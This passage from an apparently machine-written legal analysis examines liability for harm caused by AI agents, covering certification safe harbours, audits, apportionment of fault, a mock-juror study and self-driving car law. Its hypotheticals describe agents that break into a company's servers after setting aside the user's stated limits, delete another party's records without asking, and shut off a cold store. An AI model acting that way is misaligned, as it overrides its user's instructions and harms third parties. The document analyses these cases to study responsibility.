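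Behaviour outside the test set is harder, because people want a certificate so they can predict what an agent will do in untested situations. A certifier might compare one break-in among many thousands of runs to the single faulty pair of shoes in *Hanberry*. That comparison is weak if every copy of the agent runs on the same model, because a tendency to get around barriers is then more like a design flaw. Even then, the certifier would be liable only if a competent tester would have looked for that tendency. Failing to test for it would have been easier to defend before the Hugging Face incident.

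### What became of California's SB 813

Some lawmakers have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits if they submit to outside checks. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes this as certification to a heightened standard of care in return for protection from some liability. The best-known such bill is California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. Under its March 2025 version, a developer certified by a private body that the state's attorney general had approved would have had a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

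The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), illustrated the bill's effect with a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and uses it anyway. If a pedestrian died, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer, and the certifier would at most lose its official status. The committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, expected to be one of the few organisations qualified to certify.

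Sen. Jerry McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a *rebuttable presumption*, an assumption that a court makes until someone produces evidence against it. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but the presumption would not have covered deployers. The bill stalled in 2025, and lawmakers rewrote it the following year. It became law on 9 September 2026 without the presumption, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A state agency must take steps by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations". *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

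Ohio's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced in the 2025–2026 legislature, would give certified firms stronger protection. It would create a presumption against liability for any risk that a licensed organisation has verified. A victim could overcome it only with *clear and convincing* evidence, a higher standard than civil claims normally require. The victim would have to prove that the defendant committed a listed wrong and that this caused the injury. These wrongs include recklessness, misleading the verifier, and failing to tell it about newly discovered risks or material changes.

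The family of the heart patient, suing over a certified hospital agent, would face very different obstacles under each version:

| Rule | The family's claim |
|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Fails unless they prove intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, as amended in April 2025 | Succeeds against the developer only if they can rebut the presumption of care; ordinary law applies to the hospital |
| Ohio's H. B. 628, as introduced | Fails unless they prove a listed wrong, and that it caused the death, by clear and convincing evidence |
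| SB 813, as enacted | Ordinary law applies |

The April 2025 presumption would have changed little in an ordinary negligence claim, because the family already has to prove carelessness. It could have mattered more under a rule like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself. The Ohio bill goes much further. Because ordinary carelessness is not on its list, a developer that had been open with its verifier and followed the verifier's instructions could escape liability for a careless design.

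These protections all concern injury and property damage, so none of them would have affected the claims of Z or the identity theft victims. The Ohio presumption would also not protect a developer whose agent caused a kind of harm the verifier had not examined.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of claimants' lawyers, opposed SB 813's original defence as unnecessary. It argued that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and that victims should be able to challenge a poor one. This is a strong objection to making certification conclusive, but it applies less to a weak presumption of care, which might persuade firms to take tests they would otherwise avoid.

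Other states have been cautious. A Connecticut law signed in May 2026 set up a pilot programme for verifying AI models. CBIA, the state's business lobby, complains in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the pilot offers no true safe harbour and that state agencies may not consider a firm's verification in enforcement actions. In April, Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations, according to Fathom (2026).

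### Compulsory audits and the White House deadline

Illinois has made outside audits compulsory without offering protection in return. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's July 2026 statute as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit duty starts in January 2028 and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

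Under the bill that Illinois legislators passed, the auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a summary. A customer who relied on the summary to choose an agent would face the same difficulty as Caparo, because the audit is meant to check the developer's compliance, not to help customers choose.

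At federal level, AI companies' commitments to hire auditors are voluntary. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are also to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by then. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Whether outsiders could sue these auditors will depend largely on what the auditors publish and for whom. If the auditors report only to the companies that hired them, nobody else will be able to claim reliance on their findings.

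### Careful testers or no testers?

Lord Steyn's worry in *Marc Rich* that liability would make certifiers avoid risky work applies strongly to AI because there are few testers. In a letter to California legislators, the state's Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups described the AI auditing sector as "virtually non-existent". A nonprofit that tests models on a small budget could not survive one large damages award, and might stop publishing its results. An auditor that stays in the market might test less ambitiously or hedge its conclusions until they are useless to customers.

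Yet in the same letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the groups argued that auditors should face legal consequences for negligence. They were opposing an audit bill, so it suited them to set demanding conditions. But their point is sound, since companies, courts and the public have little reason to trust auditors who lose nothing by being careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also worried that certifiers competing for developers' business would be tempted to lower their standards. Victims do not choose the certifier, so the risk that they will sue gives it a reason to keep its standards high.

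TÜV Rheinland still certifies products and *Good Housekeeping* still awards its seal, so a duty of care need not destroy the market. But both belong to large companies, so their survival is weak evidence that a small AI testing firm would survive too. A limited duty would probably do less damage than a general one. An assurer could be liable, up to a cap, for failing to run the tests it described, running them incompetently, or ignoring evidence that the agent was dangerous. If it were liable for all harm from unforeseen behaviour, it would in effect be insuring the developer.

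This choice matters more when the safe harbour is strong. Under the Ohio bill, a certificate could defeat the family's claims against both the developer and the hospital, and a court that followed *Marc Rich* might then reject their claim against the verifier. The bill would have the attorney general revoke the verifier's licence if a verified system caused the kind of material harm it was supposed to prevent, but revocation would not compensate the family.

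## How is the loss divided among several parties?

More than one party is often at fault when an agent causes harm. Suppose the events firm lets Y's assistant control the heating and refrigeration at a venue. A freelance planner tells the agent to cut the energy bill however it can. Overnight it switches off a cold store and spoils $100,000 of a caterer's food. A jury finds the events firm, as deployer, 55% at fault for giving the agent that control without any approval step. It finds the planner, who has no money, 35% at fault as user for the careless instruction, and the caterer 10% at fault for muting the cold store's alarm.

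### Who bears the planner's share?

Most American states reduce a victim's award by the victim's own share of the fault, a rule called *comparative fault*. The caterer can therefore recover at most $90,000. English courts also reduce the award instead of refusing it, and Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT accepts this partial defence in claims over AI harm.

How much the caterer collects depends on which liability rule applies. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so the firm pays $55,000 and the caterer loses the planner's $35,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the caterer can collect the full $90,000 from the firm. The firm can then bring a *contribution* claim against the planner for the $35,000, but it will recover nothing.

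Many states have adopted compromises between these rules, several of which appear in Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a study of how jurors divide fault when AI causes harm. The caterer would recover very different amounts under them:

| Rule | The caterer recovers |
|---|---|
| Several liability | $55,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 |
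| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with most of the fault, as in Texas | $90,000 |
| The same, but with a threshold of 60%, as in Pennsylvania | $55,000 |
| Several liability, with the missing share split between the firm and the caterer in proportion to their fault | $84,615 |
| Contributory negligence, an older rule under which a victim with any fault gets nothing | $0 |

In the fifth row, the firm and the caterer divide the planner's $35,000 in the ratio 55 to 10, so the firm takes on about $29,615 and the caterer about $5,385.

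The result would also change if the planner were the firm's employee, because courts generally add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2021 Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's threshold. The events firm would likewise be liable for 90%, and the caterer could collect $90,000 from it even under several liability.

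Under the EU's new product liability directive, victims can hold two or more companies jointly and severally liable for the same damage. In England, a defendant that has paid can seek contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. A&O Shearman notes that the NHS Trust with the faulty diagnostic tool would have to use this Act to recover from the tool's developer. If the developer had gone out of business, the Trust would bear the whole loss, even if it had been careful.

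Joint and several liability also spares the victim some of the work of tracing fault through the supply chain. The caterer needs to prove only that the firm's carelessness helped to cause the loss, and the defendants can then argue among themselves about each one's share. Members of IMDA's group saw similar advantages in a strict liability scheme shared by a defined group of companies, though they expected the technical evidence to make disputes over contribution slow.

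### Shares in Alice's case

IMDA assigns no percentages in Alice's case. It lists what each party controlled and which reasonable measures that control made possible, and suggests that control could also guide the division of liability. The right-hand column below adds what might raise or lower each share:

| Party | What it could have done | Effect on its share |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose how often it fails to ask for confirmation | Higher if it knew of a weakness and did not disclose it |
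| Tooling provider | Block websites known to be harmful | Probably none, because the browser tool correctly carried out the actions the agent chose |
| Company Y | Test whether the agent obeys its user and whether it breaks the law; build in approval features | Probably the largest if it skipped the tests or let approvals depend on a prompt |
| Alice | Set limits in her prompts; watch the agent work | Little or none, because she repeated her limits with every new task |
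| Z | Secure its servers; use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep out automated visitors | None if industry-standard security was enough |
| The strangers | Choose where to store their documents | None |

It also helps Alice that the agent mentioned her instruction in its written reasoning and set it aside, so a stricter prompt would probably not have prevented the break-in. IMDA also doubts that a user should have to constantly watch a general-purpose agent she bought to save effort. Alice might bear a larger share of the loss if she had been the *authorising party* for a riskier setting, for example by switching off an approval step that Y had built into the software.

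If Z's security was inadequate, a court could reduce its award for the downtime, and the strangers could sue Z as well. Z could not recover from anyone for the maintenance outage, which began before the agent arrived.

Suppose a court accepted that Y and the model developer owed the strangers a duty of care, and found Y 70% at fault and the developer 30%. Under several liability, a stranger who had lost $10,000 would have to win against both companies to recover it all. Under joint and several liability, the stranger could collect the $10,000 from Y alone.

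Control is only a rough guide to fault, since a party can control something and manage it well. If every party took reasonable care, there is no fault to divide. Control can also be hard to see from outside. In a working document that lists the errors each party might make, IMDA notes that it matters how easily a claimant could discover them. Alice's prompts are in a log, whereas the evidence of a flaw in the model's training may be in data that only the developer holds. A court that relied on the evidence easiest to obtain could therefore give users too large a share of the loss.

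### Moving the loss by contract

Companies often use three kinds of contract term to agree in advance which of them will bear a loss. In a *disclaimer*, one party denies responsibility for certain losses. A *cap* limits the amount one party can claim from the other, and an *indemnity* is one party's promise to cover the other's liability.

Suppose the agent had spoiled the events firm's own food, and the firm's contract with Y capped claims at a year's subscription of $6,000. The firm would bear at least $94,000 of the loss, however badly Y had tested the agent. The cap would not limit the caterer's claims, because the caterer never agreed to it.

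An indemnity also does not affect the outsider's rights, but it changes who finally bears the loss. Suppose no planner is involved, the caterer is blameless, and the court finds Y and the events firm each half at fault for the caterer's $100,000 loss. Y pays the caterer $50,000. If the firm had promised to indemnify Y, it must repay Y that money as well as paying its own $50,000 share, so it bears the whole loss. If the firm is bankrupt, the promise is worthless and Y still bears its $50,000.

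If the strangers sued Y, Y might argue that the term making Alice responsible for the agent is a promise by her to repay Y. But the wording is vague for such a large commitment, and Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act limit some terms of this kind. A disclaimer can help Y more against a claim by Alice herself. IMDA's group thought it might show that Y never owed her a duty of care, or owed her only a narrow one.

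A company with more bargaining power could also reserve the right to cancel any deal its agent makes. Some members of the group asked whether there should be a limit on how far a company can avoid responsibility by warning that things may go wrong. Nguyen and colleagues regard the split between a model's developer and its corporate deployer as mostly a matter for contract, because companies of similar size can negotiate.

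### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado has limited this freedom for one kind of claim. The state's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, credit or education. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 act that never came into operation (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

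Suppose the events firm uses Y's software to choose waiters, and a rejected applicant sues for age discrimination under state law. The court must divide fault between the firm and Y according to their relative fault. The statute does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law provides, so the applicant may have to collect from each company separately. It also does not give applicants a new right to sue.

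Y is liable only if the firm used the software in a way that Y had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the firm had turned a restaurant-booking assistant into a recruitment tool without Y's involvement, Y would not be liable under this rule, but the firm would still be responsible for what it did.

The statute also makes some indemnities void. A company cannot make the other cover damages for discrimination that resulted from its own acts or omissions, so a large vendor cannot use its standard terms to pass its share of the damages to a small customer. The rule does not apply to a developer whose customer used the software in an unintended way, as long as the developer had met its disclosure duties. Both companies can still buy insurance.

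This rule would not help anyone in Alice's case, because a break-in is not a discriminatory decision. It also leaves open how a judge should measure relative fault. Its list of intended uses is a helpful start for software sold for one purpose, but it is much less helpful for a general assistant that Y advertises for all kinds of everyday errands.

### When jurors blame the machine

In the United States, juries usually decide the percentages. Some jurors may think that the agent itself was at fault, but they cannot give it a share, so they must put that fault somewhere else. Nguyen and colleagues tested where it goes. They published their plan in advance and recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each acted as a juror in two of four invented cases, in which a victim had lost $100,000 and sued both the AI's user and the company that had developed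 and deployed it:

- *Fake kidnapping*: a fan clones an influencer's voice to make recordings of her crying for help, partly with AI, and posts them online. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom.
- *Weight-loss plan*: a man gives a friend an AI-written diet and adds his own advice to fast. The friend ignores the AI's warning about kidney conditions and ends up in hospital.
- *Leaked manuscript*: an editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces passages for strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal.
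- *Data loss*: a restaurant owner gives an AI system the password to a server he shares with a shop, and asks it to fix his slow website. It deletes the shop's records to free up space, without asking him.

In the first phase, the jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 jurors who had passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so most often in the manuscript and data-loss cases, where the deployer's system had contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because it acted "without checking with anyone first". People who thought AI systems had more ability to plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame them.

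In the second phase, the researchers told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had given identical answers in the manuscript case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They reassigned the AI's 15% in three different ways. The table below shows their new answers, and what a victim who had lost $100,000 would collect if the user had no money:

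| Victim / deployer / user | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The juror in the top row gave all the AI's fault to the deployer. The juror in the middle row scaled up the other three parties' shares in proportion. The last juror cut the deployer's share and put much more of the fault on the victim and the user.

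The researchers call the movement of fault from the AI to the victim or user *blame leakage*, and measure it in two ways. The first assumes the deployer should absorb all the AI's fault, so both the middle and the last juror leaked blame. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user only in 31, to the victim only in 23, and to both in 17. The second measure accepts proportional scaling, so only the last juror leaked blame, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 answers (27%).

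The lower figure is better evidence that some jurors shift blame towards people, because the higher one depends on the assumption that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does. That assumption is the point in dispute, and Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to it. Even the lower figure may include some changes of mind unrelated to the AI, because no comparison group answered the question again with the AI still on the list. In two of the cases, the researchers had also written the facts so that the deployer had not caused the harm, so it was reasonable to give the AI's fault to someone else. However, about three quarters of the answers that blamed the AI came from the other two cases.

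The third phase tested whether jurors would change their percentages of fault once they knew how these affected payment. Some learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability, while a comparison group learned only several liability and comparative fault. All could see on screen how much each party would pay. Jurors crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 answers under the threshold rules and in 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One juror cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which avoided a rule that denies any money to a victim with half the fault, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation. None of the jurors who crossed a threshold mentioned the money when explaining why.

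Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability whenever two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that cannot be divided. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some pollution cases. As the table shows, if blame moves to a user with no money, the proposal would let the victim collect that user's share from the deployer. If blame moves to the victim, the victim loses that share of the compensation with or without joint and several liability. In 23 of the 97 answers, the extra blame went only to the victim.

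The proposal would be hard on small companies. A deployer with 1% of the fault could owe almost the whole award if the other defendant was bankrupt, and the researchers accept that this may slow innovation by smaller firms. A threshold like the one in Texas would reduce this burden, but it would also leave claimants unprotected when jurors had pushed the deployer's share below half.

The experiment gives only limited support for changing the law. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they neither heard witnesses nor debated with other jurors. The researchers conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault just to reach a company with money. For joint and several liability, though, their data are compatible with anything from a 6-point fall to a 7.5-point rise in findings that would help the victim. The study also treats developer and deployer as one company, so it does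 not test how jurors would divide fault between Y and the firm that trained its model.

### The nearest human

Blame can shift to people even when nobody has ruled out blaming the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described accidents in which a person with limited control over an automated system took most of the blame when it failed. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person, usually the nearest operator, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

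After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers reported that human error was mainly responsible. The operators had shut off emergency pumps, but they had no direct gauge of the cooling water in one of the tanks and relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car was running with an automatic braking function disabled.

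Elish gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She suggests that crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. A civil trial usually comes much later, after both sides have exchanged evidence, which should give operators some protection.

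Elish wrote about public blame, not legal liability, although she thought one could influence the other. The mock-juror experiment is closer to a legal decision and supports her only in part. On the stricter measure, jurors moved extra blame to the user in 16 of the 95 answers and to the victim, who had not been operating anything, in 13. In most answers they did neither.

Her argument applies best to AI agents when a person has formal authority over actions that they cannot realistically check. A jury might give a large share of the fault to an approver who had far too many requests to check. The firm still has to pay that share if the approver is an employee, but under several liability it does not if the approver is a freelancer or a customer like Alice.

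## How do self-driving car rules tie liability to the automation level?

Legislators have already tied liability for road vehicles to an authorised level of automation. Britain has two such statutes, one on compensation for victims and one mainly on driving offences. In 2025, a Florida jury applied ordinary product liability law to a crash in which the driver was officially in charge, and made the manufacturer pay as well.

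The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) and runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). The most important boundary for lawyers is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without waiting for a warning. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as motorway traffic jams, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. From Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

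The SAE level numbers do not match the five levels that Feng and colleagues use for agents. A driver at SAE Level 3 is most like the approver at level 4 of their scale, whom the agent contacts only when it needs help.

### Britain's insurers pay first

Suppose Alice buys a car that can lawfully drive itself on motorways. While she reads her email, the car hits a van and breaks the van driver's leg. He would ordinarily have to prove that the other driver was careless, but nobody was driving. If he sued the manufacturer, he would have to prove a defect.

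The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* spares him both tasks. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the resulting death, injury or property damage, whether or not anyone was at fault. Alice can also claim for her own injuries. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the van driver, such as the manufacturer of a defective car. If nobody else was liable, the insurer bears the loss.

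The insurer pays the van driver less if his carelessness contributed to the accident. It pays Alice nothing if the accident was wholly due to her carelessness in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate. Her policy may also exclude her own losses if she made forbidden changes to the car's software or ignored a safety-critical update. She is therefore still responsible under these rules for her decision to hand over control, although the official explanatory notes to the Act compare the occupant of such a car to a passenger.

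### Who answers when the car breaks the speed limit?

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with offences and allows the government to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally" in the locations and circumstances where it will do so. The authorisation must specify those locations and circumstances, how the occupant switches the feature on and off, and whether the car needs someone on board who can take over, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

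Each vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* adds that a car that can travel with no one in charge on board also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. If the vehicle speeds, the regulator can fine the self-driving entity or order it to correct the problem, but the entity does not stand trial in the driver's place.

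A person who could take the controls but is not using them, while the car drives itself, is the *user-in-charge*. She is immune from offences arising from the way the car drives, but the immunity has limits:

| What happens | Alice's position |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself | Immune |
| She takes over just as the car's mistake carries it through a red light | Immune, unless careless driving of her own contributed |
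| The car asks her to take over, and she is still reading when the time allowed runs out | Liable for later offences like any driver, unless the car's breach of certain authorisation requirements caused them |
| She is drunk or has no licence | Liable, because the immunity covers only the way the car drives |
| She tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to | Liable |
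| The car stops in an illegal parking place, and she walks away | Liable |

Alice would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, usually, that any time allowed for taking over had not run out. But she would keep her immunity if the government had withdrawn the car's authorisation and she could not reasonably have known.

The insurer rule has applied in Great Britain, but not Northern Ireland, since April 2021 (Goudkamp's chapter on the 2018 Act). It covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The immunity for users did not take effect when the 2024 Act became law. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* warns that the Act is light on detail and needs several sets of regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully from the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services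 from spring 2026.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a Level 2 car. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida summarised the evidence before trial in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane country road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steered the car within its lane and kept its distance from traffic. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car displayed a warning that it would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, and it crashed about 66 seconds later.

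McGee was reaching for his dropped phone as the car approached a junction. The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later accepted that it was his job to notice stop signs, and that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. He had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months of owning the car, which the system records when a driver repeatedly ignores its warnings to pay attention. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again.

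In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. The jurors put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share roughly $43 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that $19.5 million of that share was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jurors also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled with the victims.

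### Why Tesla paid for a Level 2 car

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because a Level 2 driver is responsible for the car. Judge Beth Bloom had rejected that argument before the trial because an injury can have more than one legal cause. McGee's admission that he had failed to drive safely did not rule out Tesla's design as another cause. The jury gave no reasons, but the victims' lawyers made three arguments connecting the design to the crash.

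Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could turn it on while driving on a country road with junctions. Tesla replied that at Level 2, unlike Level 3, the driver decides when the system is suitable. The jury therefore had to decide whether a manufacturer may leave that choice to drivers when it knows which roads are unsuitable.

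The second argument was that Tesla did little about inattentive drivers. After a fatal crash in 2016, federal investigators had advised six carmakers, including Tesla, to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Mary Cummings, one of the victims' experts, thought a change Tesla made in a later recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot on the day of the crash.

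The lawyers also argued that Tesla had led drivers to expect too much. McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The federal road safety agency later criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. The lawyers' argument about expectations had the weakest support, because McGee also accepted that his car was not self-driving and did not think statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had influenced his purchase.

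Tesla had substantial evidence on its side. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and the victims' experts could not rule out that McGee would have reached for his phone in any car. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade associations in support of Tesla's appeal, adds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The victims had faulted the car for lacking location limits, camera monitoring of the driver and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The brief argues that none of these was standard at the time, and that braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop suddenly for no reason.

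That objection is persuasive about braking but much less so about the strikeouts. Tesla's software was already counting them, so restricting a driver with 23 did not obviously require new hardware. Industry custom is also a weaker defence when investigators had specifically advised the company to do more.

### The appeal

In August 2025 Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car had no defect and that McGee alone caused the crash. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The article also reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash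 data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist.

The states want the whole judgment reversed or a new trial. If the court upholds the finding of liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or cap them at three times the compensation Tesla owes, which would set a limit of about $128 million. If the court multiplied the victims' total losses instead, the limit would be about $387 million and the $200 million punitive award would stand. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

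Tesla later avoided a similar trial by settling a lawsuit in September 2026 over a driver's death in a 2023 Autopilot crash with a parked fire truck, according to *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026).

### Promises at Level 3

Some carmakers have volunteered to accept liability once the driver no longer has to watch the road. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 and has said it takes responsibility for the system's driving when customers use it properly. At launch the system worked only in heavy motorway traffic, at up to 60 km/h.

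Such promises are easier to make because the manufacturer has already restricted when the system can run. Company Y's terms, by contrast, let Alice's assistant run almost any errand and leave responsibility with her. Y could make a similar promise for restaurant bookings on approved websites, but making one for everything the assistant can do in a browser would be rash.

### Applying the British scheme to agents

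*Levels of Autonomy* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the British approach for AI agents. A longer version, Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), sets out five levels based on how broad an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can reach outside systems. Users would carry most of the liability for harm at the lower levels. As agents become more autonomous and users lose control, liability would shift towards the developers, including the model's trainer and the firm that builds the agent. The brief suggests that strict liability may suit some agents at level 5, where people have little chance to intervene.

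The proposal gives a sensible result in Alice's case. She gave a general assistant an open-ended task on the open web, so most of the liability would move to Y and the model developer. The result at level 3 is less clear. In the brief's summary, liability starts to shift at that level, but in its main argument users remain "in charge" until level 4.

The brief also describes British law as more protective of users than it is. The 2018 Act gives the victim an easier defendant, the insurer, but does not bar a claim against the car's occupant. It preserves other people's liability, so the insurer could still pursue an occupant whose carelessness made her liable.

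The differences between cars and agents create more serious difficulties. Driving is one task with a familiar standard, the careful and competent driver, and the government can authorise a car for motorways alone. An agent that only resets passwords could be authorised just as narrowly, but Alice's assistant could not, because its usefulness depends on attempting errands that nobody listed in advance. Interface acknowledges that driving is a more bounded activity.

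The proposed levels also combine the range of things an agent can do with how independently it acts, which Feng and colleagues treat separately. A single number seems unlikely to divide liability fairly for both an agent that resets passwords unattended and one that can use the whole web but needs approval for every action.

An agent's level can also change far more often than that of a car, which is either driving itself or not. An administrator may withdraw an agent's database access in the morning and restore it after lunch, and the user may waive approval for a single task. A court would first have to establish which permissions applied when the harm happened. It would then have to choose between the stated level and the actual one, which differed in Alice's case because her agent ignored her approval rule. The actual level is the better guide there, because otherwise she would be liable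 as an approver for a decision she never had the chance to make.

The British scheme relies on the government to decide whether a car is safe enough to drive itself. No authority does this for agents generally, and a user who turns off every approval may be choosing the autonomy level herself. If her liability fell automatically as autonomy rose, she could reduce it by supervising less. Interface recognises this problem and would keep users responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it where they can. The 2024 Act has a partial equivalent, since a person who tampers with a car to use it outside its authorisation loses her immunity, but turning off an agent's approvals in an ordinary settings menu is not tampering.

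Compensation would be the hardest part to copy for AI agents. Britain could make motor insurers pay first because drivers already had to buy insurance, but people who use agents generally do not have to. Neither the 2018 Act nor the EU's product liability directive covers purely financial loss, so a law designed for agents would need to cover it expressly.

The rule on handing back control is easier to adapt to agents. Under the 2024 Act, when a car issues a request to take over, the occupant gets a set time to respond before she becomes responsible. The same grace period would suit an agent's approval request sent to Alice at midnight. If no one answers, a car must still stop safely in traffic, while an agent can usually just wait, although stopping halfway through a database change may cause damage.

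In *Benavides*, Tesla had records showing that its official account of the driver's role was unrealistic. Companies that run agents can collect similar evidence, as Anthropic did on automatic approvals in Claude Code. A victim's lawyers could use that evidence against a developer that blames the customer for poor supervision.

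## Does liability lead firms to delegate too much or too little?

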